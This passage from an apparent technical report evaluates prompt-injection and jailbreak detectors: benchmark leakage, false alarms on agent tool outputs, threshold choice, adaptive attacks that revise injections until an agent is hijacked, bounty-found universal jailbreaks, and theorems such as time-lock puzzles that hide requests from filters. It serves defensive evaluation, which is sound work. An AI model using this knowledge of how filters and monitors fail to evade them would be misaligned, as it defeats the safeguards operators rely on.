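Since the Enron emails are all harmless, every error on them is a false positive. The false-positive rate was 0.8% when the probe had been trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it had not. A company that screens its email with such a probe could see a similar increase.

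Results on a new dataset also depend heavily on the underlying model. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a collection of injections in tool responses, while the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B detected none.

Eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so knowing which dataset a text came from reveals its label. A second classifier identified the source dataset from the model's activations 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. A detector could use the same information, but this result does not prove that it does. To look for evidence that it does, Fomin broke the activations down into more interpretable features. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 lost at least half their weight when some dataset was left out of training. Deleting those 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that they cause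 the gap. The single-class datasets do not explain the whole gap either, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 points across five datasets that mix both classes.

None of seven standard remedies closed the gap. Two of them were reweighting the datasets and training the detector against a second model that predicts the source. Another, deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the source, lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing. This suggests that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify an attack.

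Leave-one-dataset-out testing can still overestimate how well a detector handles unfamiliar data if a similar dataset remains in training. Probes detected 71.1% of plainly harmful requests when one of the two collections of such requests was left out of training, and 44.6% when both were left out. The test can also underestimate how well a detector will work in use if the held-out dataset looks nothing like the traffic the operator expects.

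### New prompts for finished detectors

A customer who downloads a finished detector cannot retrain it 18 times, but can write new prompts to test it. Young (2025) did this for ten guard models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Qwen3Guard 8B labelled 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. For IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, the difference was 6.5 percentage points.

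More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard that seldom flags anything would do better on the public set. This difference cannot explain most of Qwen3Guard's drop, because its scores imply that it caught more than 80% of the public attacks and at most 49 of the 135 new ones. But Young wrote many of the new attacks to look like research or business requests, which may make them harder for any guard to catch, whether or not it was trained on the public ones.

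### Fifteen detectors on agents' tool outputs

Most benchmarks consist of prompts and documents, but a detector that protects an agent reads tool outputs such as calendar records and payment confirmations. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Zhuowen Liu (October 2026) tested fifteen free detectors on such outputs, along with two general models that served as judges.

The tests use three benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates an agent that handles office work, travel, banking and team chat. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. BIPIA inserts instructions into emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

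AgentDojo and τ-bench both supply the correct sequence of tool calls for every task. This allowed Liu to produce labelled outputs without running an agent:

1. A program carries out the correct calls in the unmodified environment and records what each tool returns. Nobody has planted anything, so every output is clean. This gave 339 clean outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench.
2. The program plants an attack in the environment, for example in a calendar entry, and repeats the same calls.
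3. It labels an output as injected if it differs from the clean output of the same call.

Liu first tried a simpler method, searching the outputs for the attack text. AgentDojo reformats long text when returning it, so this method labelled every output containing one type of attack as clean.

τ-bench has no attacks of its own, so Liu added instructions from InjecAgent to product names, which an outside seller could write. The AgentDojo figures below cover three attack templates, and a test with five others gave broadly similar results. The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold. The other three give the share of injections caught at a 1% false-positive rate on each benchmark.

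| Detector | Clean AgentDojo outputs flagged | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught | BIPIA injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
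| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B as judge | not given | not given | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | not given | not given | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

Of the fifteen detectors, PIGuard ranks first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a comparison published by Mozilla.ai in November 2025, used BIPIA's email and table tasks. According to Liu, it concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively. That conclusion would be badly wrong for an agent like the one in AgentDojo.

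False alarms accumulate over a task. An AgentDojo task involves 3.5 tool outputs on average, and Liu counts a task as stopped if the detector flags any of them. If ProtectAI v2 flagged each output independently with a probability of 30.1%, it would stop 1 − 0.699^3.5, or about 71%, of harmless tasks, which is close to the measured 69.1%. Many of the flagged outputs are trivial. For example, PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible score, 1.00.

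Counting stopped tasks in a clean environment also avoids a flaw in tests that count how many tasks an agent completes under attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some AgentDojo injections overwrite content the task needs. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injection has replaced the bill's contents, so the agent cannot finish the task even if it ignores the attack.

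Liu uses Kendall's rank correlation to compare how two benchmarks rank the detectors. It is the number of detector pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score around 0. For detection at a 1% false-positive rate, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. With only fifteen detectors, none of these correlations differs reliably from zero.

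The ranking by false alarms was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks. However, false alarms on ordinary prose are a poor guide to false alarms on agent data. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of clean outputs from AgentDojo and 66.9% from τ-bench.

### What the detectors had trained on

Liu suspected that training data explained the rankings. Only two training sets were public enough to examine, and Liu searched both for the opening characters of each benchmark's attacks. In PIGuard's training set, Liu also searched for the opening characters of BIPIA's clean documents.

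PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. These contained 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and 31% of its clean emails, but none of the attacks in its test half. Liu used only the test half for the main results. Including the other attacks would have raised PIGuard's detection rate from 95.1% to 97.9%, so memorized attacks account for little of the score. But both halves come from the same generator and use the same kinds of documents, so BIPIA's split inflates PIGuard's score just as a random split would.

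PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts rather than as parts of tool outputs. Having seen the attack text did not appear to help PIGuard on τ-bench. It detected 52.1% of the tool outputs that contained one of these 53 attacks and 55.8% of those that contained one of the other nine, though nine attacks are too few for a precise comparison.

Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, shows the reverse. Liu found no attacks from any of the three benchmarks in the five training datasets most likely to contain them. Those datasets do contain instructions planted in documents and tool responses, as the agent benchmarks do.

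Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs. The comparison within PIGuard supports this fairly well, but the rest of the evidence is weaker because it compares detectors that also differ in age, size and design. Sheltron's developers trained it for agents too, but it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections. Prompt Guard 2's documentation mentions no training on agent data, yet the detector caught more than half of the injections on both agent benchmarks with almost no false alarms. Training on similar inputs seems helpful but neither necessary nor sufficient for good detection.

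The format of a text affects false alarms. AgentDojo returns records in which every value has a label, such as "message". When Liu removed the labels, PIGuard's false-positive rate at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7% on one test set, and it still caught about 74% of injections. Sheltron accepts a tag for a text's source. Tagging τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. Operators can make such changes at no cost, but they do not make a poor detector good. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of the AgentDojo injections even without the labels.

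### Judges that know the user's task

The two judges received the user's request and the tool output, and had to detect whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. They scored between 54% and 78% on the agent benchmarks, which is respectable for models with no special training, although the best dedicated detectors did better. The Llama judge could not have memorized AgentDojo, because its training data ends six months before the benchmark appeared.

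The judges tend to miss attacks with certain goals. BIPIA groups its attacks by goal. The Qwen judge caught 69% and 61% of the attacks in two groups that involve code, but only 1% of those that change how the assistant answers the user's own question, for instance by making it reverse the text. Liu tried only one prompt, which covers unrequested actions and tasks, so the judge may not have counted a change of style.

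Attacks that ask for an unrelated, harmless task were the hardest for almost every detector to catch. PIGuard caught 93% of them, the first version of Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other detector caught more than 20%. Such attacks may do little damage by themselves, but they show that a stranger can control the assistant.

When a general model is used as a judge to detect injections, the wording of its prompt can matter more than the choice of detector. Fomin gave Llama 3.1 8B four prompts for the same task. The share of injections it caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false-positive rate from 0.5% to 18.9%. A published score for such a judge therefore applies only to the prompt used in the test.

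### Over-defense, disguise and shift

Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench to measure several kinds of unfamiliarity separately. Besides an ordinary test set, it has:

- 1,472 harmless texts that discuss security, system prompts and similar subjects
- 405 attacks disguised by look-alike letters, digits in place of letters, or invisible characters
- 2,000 texts from medicine, law, finance and programming, half of them attacks
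- 1,998 texts in new formats, such as inside a data record or after a line that resembles a system prompt, again half of them attacks

The first three detectors in the table were trained on the benchmark's own training set, so only they had an advantage on the ordinary test. The simplest uses only the weights of words and word pairs.

| Detector | F1, ordinary test | Security-related harmless texts flagged | Disguised attacks caught | F1, specialist fields | Harmless texts in new formats flagged |
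|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.988 | 38% | 99% | 0.960 | 81% |
| Fine-tuned DistilBERT | 0.983 | 47% | 99% | 0.889 | 78% |
| Word-weighting model | 0.966 | 41% | 97% | 0.951 | 79% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 22% | 91% | 0.910 | 45% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.539 | 15% | 32% | 0.190 | 33% |

The first three detectors did very well on disguised texts, but their training data contained the same kinds of disguise. The high detection rates for new formats may also be partly due to how Shire and Kim made those texts. They adapted them from the security-related texts, many of which the detectors already flagged.

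In the specialist fields, DistilBERT failed in two opposite ways, which a single summary figure does not show. It caught only 43.5% of attacks phrased in programming terms, but raised few false alarms. On legal texts, it caught 99% of attacks but also flagged about a quarter of the harmless texts, although that share varied widely between training runs.

Shire and Kim wrote 600 of the security-related texts themselves and took the other 872 from public collections of prompts and conversations. The DeBERTa detector, which flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless texts, flagged 48.1% of the texts they wrote and 31.4% of the collected ones. Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless examples in the style of their own texts to the detector's training data. After that, it flagged only 0.1% of the texts they wrote but still flagged 31.0% of the collected ones. This result strengthens the doubt about PIGuard's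 improvement on NotInject, where one model had generated both the corrective training sentences and the test sentences. Testing a fix for over-defense requires harmless texts from a different source than the training examples.

Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. Nearly a third of the security-related texts scored above 0.9, as high as most attacks. At any threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or more, the DeBERTa detector flagged at least 22.6% of the collected texts on average. These texts are deliberately difficult, so the rates do not predict false alarms in ordinary traffic, though they are more relevant to a help desk for programmers than to a recipe assistant.

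### Why the threshold must come first

A tester who tries many thresholds on the test data and reports the best one is using labels that an operator will not have. The problem is clearest when each dataset gets its own threshold. In Fomin's tests on unseen datasets, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another, but an operator has to use one threshold for all traffic. Goehausen and Sousa therefore apply a single threshold to all 16 of their datasets. When they match a competitor's false-positive rate on a particular dataset, they warn that choosing the threshold on the rows being tested slightly overstates the result.

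Even a single threshold can depend on very little data. Liu's main AgentDojo test has 585 clean outputs, so a 1% false-positive rate permits five false alarms, and the sixth-highest clean score sets the threshold. A few unusually high scores among the clean outputs made the Llama judge's threshold unstable. The judge's detection rate was 55.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 26.6% to 75.2%.

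A threshold also doesn't carry over from one version of a detector to the next. Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa detector five times with different random starting points and chose each threshold on separate validation data. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although F1 was nearly the same each time. An operator who updates a detector and keeps the old threshold could get very different error rates.

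In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on 399 harmless prompts, then tested it unchanged on other kinds of input, including BIPIA documents with an instruction at the end. Some of these instructions inserted scams or misinformation, while others only overrode the form of the answer, for example by demanding a translation. The last row shows results for a general model asked whether the input contains an injection.

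| Detector | Direct injections missed | Scams and misinformation in documents missed | Answer overrides in documents missed | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 54.8% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 13.6% | 39.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 53.2% | 21.7% | 69.3% | 1.0% | 14.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 83.7% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 8.3% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B as judge | 31.2% | 46.7% | 80.5% | 8.1% | 0.1% |

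With a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless inputs, ProtectAI v2 flagged 39.7% of harmless documents. On NotInject, the fifth kind of input, ProtectAI v2 flagged 46.0%, and the two Prompt Guards flagged 19.2% and 13.0%.

The high miss rates for answer overrides have two different causes. The judge usually scored these attacks higher than harmless documents (AUROC 0.909) and flagged almost no harmless documents, so a lower threshold would probably catch many more of them. ProtectAI v2 ranked them worse than guessing would (AUROC 0.424), and would have missed 99.3% of them even with a threshold chosen on the harmless documents themselves. Operators can correct a misplaced threshold with their own clean data, but they need to replace or retrain a detector that cannot rank attacks above harmless inputs.

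### How confident the misses are

Biswas's main question was how sure the detectors are when they miss an attack. For missed attacks with scores *pᵢ*, the severity is

S = average of (1 − pᵢ) over all missed attacks

A severity of 1 means the detector rated every missed attack as certainly harmless. Miss rates for the three trained detectors ranged from 1% to 97%, but severity was always between 0.99 and 1.00.

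Biswas acknowledges that this result is less striking than it looks. An attack counts as missed only if its score is below the threshold *t*, so its severity must be above 1 − *t*. The thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so the severity had to be above 0.972 for every detector and above 0.996 for the larger Prompt Guard. The average scores of the missed attacks, roughly 0.001 to 0.007, are better evidence that the attacks were not borderline. A system that sends only uncertain inputs to a human reviewer would probably let them through.

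Calibration error, the usual check on a detector's confidence, can be low even when the detector confidently misses attacks. It measures how far the detector's scores differ from the actual frequency of attacks. In a test on scams and misinformation in documents, the larger Prompt Guard had an error of 0.062 over all inputs but 0.907 over the attacks alone. Because only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks, a detector that gave every input a score of 0 would miss every attack and still have an overall error of only 0.072.

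Biswas also ran the 210 injected documents through two small Qwen models to see whether the missed attacks would have worked. On the larger Qwen model, 41% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate was 44% for attacks that the larger Prompt Guard had missed and 37% for those it had caught, a difference that could be due to chance. The detector therefore missed attacks that would have worked, as well as ones that would have failed anyway. However, all the document tests use BIPIA, and documents from another source might give different miss rates.

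### What a useful test report contains

The clean data should come from the system where the detector will run. For an agent, that means its own tool outputs, in the exact format the detector will receive. An operator can collect them as Liu did, by replaying the correct steps of typical tasks in an environment with no planted attacks. The data should include harmless material that is hard to classify and that real users are likely to send, such as security questions at a software company.

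Evaluators set the threshold on part of this data and test it on the rest. A report should then state the TPR at that threshold, the operator's target FPR and the FPR measured on the second part. It should also give the number of clean outputs tested, because a small sample cannot establish a low FPR. It should list detection rates separately for each attack goal and each place where an attacker could plant text, since an average can hide a group of attacks that the detector misses entirely.

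For agents, the report should also give the share of harmless tasks that the detector would stop. That share depends on the number of tool outputs per task as well as the FPR. At an FPR of 1%, if errors are independent, a detector would stop about 3% of harmless tasks with three tool outputs and 26% of those with thirty.

Finally, the report should state whether the detector was trained on the test data or on anything from the same source. A developer can search the training set for the test attacks and the clean documents around them, and can leave whole datasets out of training. Outsiders can do the search only if the training data is published, and of Liu's fifteen detectors, only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs had enough published data. A search for exact copies also misses paraphrases and new examples from the same generator, so finding no overlap does not prove that the test data is unfamiliar.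 Attacks and documents collected after the detector's release are safer test data.

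## Testing detectors against attackers who adapt

A detector can miss unfamiliar inputs by accident, and an adaptive attacker searches for those inputs. Research on image classifiers showed years ago how much difference such a search makes.

### Lessons from image classifiers

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors of altered images. Six of the ten were much less effective than people had believed, even against strong general attacks that took no account of the detectors. With white-box access, Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten. One detector caught 98.5% of altered images of handwritten digits when the attacks ignored it, but attacks that targeted it always succeeded and needed only about 10% more distortion.

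Developers responded by running their own adaptive tests. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of new defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. They still got past all thirteen defenses they examined. Developers had often reused an attack that defeated an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

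*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts this history and concludes that no defense yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* that language-model defenses may withstand fixed attacks but still fail against adaptive ones.

### What a test has to specify

Two developers can report an "adaptive" test and mean different things. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes defense-adaptive attackers, who know how the defense works, from iterative-adaptive attackers, who try repeatedly and revise each attempt based on the results. An attacker can be both. A test report should therefore state what the attacker knows, what feedback they get and how many attempts they may make.

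The report also has to define a successful attack, which should be one that gets past the detector and achieves the attacker's goal. If evaluators count every input that passes, they include some that the target model would have ignored. They also overrate the detector if they credit it for every input it flags, since some of those attacks would have failed anyway.

When evaluators try several attacks on each input, averaging the attacks' success rates can greatly understate the risk. Suppose three attacks each succeed on 30 of 100 inputs, and no two succeed on the same one. The average success rate is 30%, but an attacker who tries all three succeeds on 90 inputs. For this reason, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends scoring the best attack on each input. It also defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is complete. A developer who changes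 the detector in response to a test therefore needs to test it again.

### What failed attempts prove

If each attempt against a detector had a 1% chance of succeeding, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, so 300 failures cannot rule out a success rate of about 1% at the 95% confidence level. In general, zero successes in *n* independent attempts are consistent with a rate of up to about 3/*n* at that confidence level. A rate of 1% is high when an attacker can make thousands of attempts.

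This bound does not hold for adaptive attempts, because they are not independent. An attacker may learn enough from 300 failures to succeed on attempt 301. If the 300 attempts only reword one idea, they may provide little more evidence than a single attempt. An attacker can also reuse an attack that works, so the success rate may jump from zero to nearly 100%. The number of attempts or hours before the first success is therefore often more informative than the average success rate per attempt.

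### Paid attacks on Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results of such tests for Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with weapons. Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions of the system as follows:

1. Paid attackers got access to the defended model and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
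2. They looked for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all the questions.
3. Language models graded each answer against a list of key information, drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted if it earned at least half the score of that model.
4. An attack that answered more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

The maximum payment was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. The query counts exclude participants if the classifiers refused 5% or less of their queries, since those participants may have been using the free access for other purposes.

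| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| First two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final system, with the probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. The four universal jailbreaks for the oldest system took an average of 27 hours each, by the attackers' estimates. The one universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

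The counts are too small to rank the systems reliably. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If vulnerabilities turned up independently, the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12%. The campaigns also differed. The systems protected different Claude models, and for the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with grading criteria, and shifted payments toward universal jailbreaks.

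Expert attackers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort, although participants in the program had found none in 569,000 queries. The final system received about a third as many queries, so the failure to find a universal jailbreak for it is weak evidence that none exists.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, no matter how good the classifier was. A test should therefore attack the complete system in the form users will access.

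### BrowseSafe++

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a large static benchmark with an adaptive test for prompt injections. The researchers, from Purdue University and the AI search company Perplexity, collected 38,675 web pages that contain injections. Of these injections, 32,187 appeared on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. They rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy but left the injections unchanged.

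Every attacked page has a clean copy that differs only in lacking the injection. A detector therefore cannot succeed by recognizing a page's topic or source. Chen and colleagues use the pairs to train a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, which has 0.8 billion parameters. They add a ranking term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

log(1 + exp(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻)))

Here *f* is the detector's raw score, *x⁺* the attacked page, *x⁻* its clean copy and *m* the desired difference between their scores, set to 0.5. If both pages score 3, the term is 0.97. If the attacked page scores 3 and the clean copy −3, it falls to 0.004.

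On HTML pages, BrowseSafe-Guard had an F1 of 98.3% and flagged 1.35% of clean pages. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general models prompted to do the same task, had an F1 of 91.6% and flagged 14.3%. On the same pages converted to Markdown, a simpler text format, BrowseSafe-Guard's F1 fell to 93.3% and it flagged 7.4% of clean pages.

BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage because its training and test pages came from the same collection. The benchmark also probably contains few injections that current models cannot recognize. Most candidate pages came from a classifier already running in a browser agent. Three language models then judged each page twice, and the researchers kept only pages where at least four of the six votes were for an injection.

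### Revising the attacks

The adaptive test, BrowseSafe-Adapt, starts with an injection from the benchmark and runs an agent on the page that contains it. If the attack fails, a language model revises the injection in response to what the agent did. A program checks whether each attempt met a fixed definition of the attacker's goal. The search ends at the first success or after 64 attempts.

The table shows the share of 1,024 tasks on which attacks succeeded. In some tasks the attacker wanted to change the agent's answer, and in the others the attacker's goal required changing the simulated environment, such as its files or messages.

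| Agent | Original injection | Within 64 attempts | Within 64, changing the answer | Within 64, changing the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
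| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

An agent's resistance to the original injections is a poor predictor of its resistance to revised ones. Kimi K2 and GPT-5.5 were almost equally resistant at first, but attackers eventually succeeded on 95% of tasks with Kimi K2 and 65% with GPT-5.5. Every agent was more vulnerable to attacks on its answers than to attacks on its environment.

These agents had no separate detector. Chen and colleagues then repeated the search on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with BrowseSafe-Guard screening each page before the agent read it. The software replaced any flagged page with a notice, and the agent continued its task.

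| Measure | Without the detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, original injection | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Average attempts, counting failures as 64 | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the original attack pages, but it reduced the success rate of an attacker with 64 attempts by only about nine percentage points. A static test would therefore overstate its protection against an attacker who adapts. Nearly all the successful attacks used pages that the detector passed. In 14 cases, the attacker succeeded even though the detector blocked the page, sometimes because the goal was only to disrupt the task.

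The results also show that assuming attempts are independent can give badly wrong estimates. With the detector in place, 1.4% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 60% succeeded within eight. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, only about 10% would have succeeded within eight. After 64 attempts, the success rate was 84%, because some tasks were much harder to attack than others. If every task had been equally easy to attack, the 60% rate after eight attempts would have implied a rate of more than 99.9% after 64.

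The search used the same procedure with and without the detector. An attacker who knew how BrowseSafe-Guard worked might need fewer attempts.

### Large collections of similar attacks

An automated search can produce thousands of successful attacks that all rely on the same strategy. Suppose 950 of 1,000 test attacks are variations of one strategy and the other 50 use five different ones. A detector that recognizes only the common strategy catches 95% of the attacks but misses five of the six strategies.

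He and colleagues studied this problem in systems that train agents to resist injections. They compared two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which reward a language model for writing injections that work. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 training tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

The researchers trained agents on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates recorded correct actions. They then tested the agents against three unfamiliar attack methods on 40 new tasks. The table shows on how many tasks the most effective of the three succeeded.

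| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defense in three of four settings, but only one difference was large. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), a news report on the research, adds that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them with an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The results show that thousands of additional attacks do not necessarily improve a defense, but they are only weak evidence that more attacks make it worse.

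To find out why, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent. They reduced these descriptions to a short list of strategies, then had a model rate from 0 to 1 how well the list explained attacks from another source. RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama. PISmith's score stopped improving early in the search. Both tools encourage variety, but they do so based on differences in wording, which they can produce without changing strategy.

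PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, gives its attack tool an extra reward for each successful injection:

reward = 1 − E

where *E* is how fully the known strategies explain the injection. A reworded version of a known attack earns almost nothing. PIPETTE's collections eventually scored about 0.60 and 0.77 on the unfamiliar attacks. These scores depend on a language model's judgment and on one outside source of attacks, so they are only an approximate measure of variety.

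Evaluators of detectors could use the same approach to group attacks by strategy and report a detection rate for each group. Results would still be hard to compare across studies because, according to *AutoPI* (2026), the field has no shared list of injection techniques. Most earlier attack tools are also designed for a high success rate, and any variety in their attacks is incidental. Training a detector against a simulated attacker, as DataSentinel does, probably has the same weakness if the simulation keeps finding similar attacks.

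The range of attacks on real websites is also growing. Chen and colleagues classified injections by type, position on the page and goal. They had seen 481 combinations of these by the end of 2025 and 614 by September 2026, so a benchmark last updated in 2025 would lack more than a fifth of them.

### Detection and robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that building a detector of altered images that withstands every adaptive attack is closely tied to another unsolved problem, classifying the images correctly despite the alterations.

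In this proof, a detector is a classifier that may reject an image instead of labelling it. It is robust at distance ε for a clean image if it labels that image correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε. Given such a detector, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. An attacker alters a clean image *x* by at most ε/2, producing *x′*.
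2. The classifier runs the detector on *x′*. If the detector gives a label, that label is correct, because *x′* is within ε of *x*.
3. If the detector rejects *x′*, the classifier searches for any image within ε/2 of *x′* that the detector accepts. At least one exists, namely *x*.
4. Whatever image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from *x*, so the detector's label for it is correct.

The construction is useful for checking whether a claimed result is plausible, although the search in step 3 would take far too long for the classifier to be usable in practice. Suppose a developer claims 90% robust accuracy for a detector on a standard set of small photographs, when attackers may change each color value by up to 8 out of 255. If the claim is true, the construction gives a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4 out of 255, where the best known result at the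 time was about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known. Researchers have since defeated many of these detectors.

The reverse also holds, so a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector robust at ε. Both proofs assume that the attacker can make only small changes and that the correct label stays the same. These assumptions fit an altered photograph well but a prompt injection poorly, because an injection can add whole sentences.

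### Limits on filters for language models

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to prove a limit on filters that does apply to text. They rely on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long time to solve, even with many computers. A harmless-looking prompt contains a harmful request locked in such a puzzle. The target model has enough time to solve it, but a filter that runs for much less time does not, so the filter cannot distinguish these prompts from ordinary ones.

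The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally believe.
- The filter runs much faster than the target model and cannot read its internal state.
- The target model has been specially constructed to find and solve the puzzles.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model is contrived but note that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. This conclusion is broader than the theorem, which proves only that some models defeat every fast external filter. The theorem also does not cover probes, because they read the target model's activations.

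A similar proof applies to filters that check outputs, even those that run for longer than the target model. It covers cases where harm is difficult to recognize, such as a business plan with a hidden harmful effect. A filter can still recognize dangerous instructions that an answer states openly.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a defense that rewrites prompts will always leave some of them unsafe if it does not alter safe prompts and if small changes in a prompt produce only small changes in its output. The result does not apply to detectors that reject inputs.

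*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that no filter can perfectly enforce some rules about what a model may output, assuming the model can produce any finite text. A filter can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if some algorithm can always decide whether an output breaks the rule. Such an algorithm exists for a ban on particular phrases but not for a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action, so every filter for the second ban makes infinitely many mistakes. Those mistakes may still be extremely rare in use, because the theorem sets no minimum average error rate. Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule specify how many errors are acceptable, under what conditions of use and against what kind of attacker.

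### Raising the attacker's cost

Even with these limits, an imperfect detector is useful because attackers have limited time and money. BrowseSafe-Guard raised the average number of attempts by about 75%, from 9.7 to 17.0. The universal jailbreak for Anthropic's exchange classifier took 100 hours. Many people would give up long before that, and each failed attempt gives the operator a chance to notice the attack and respond.

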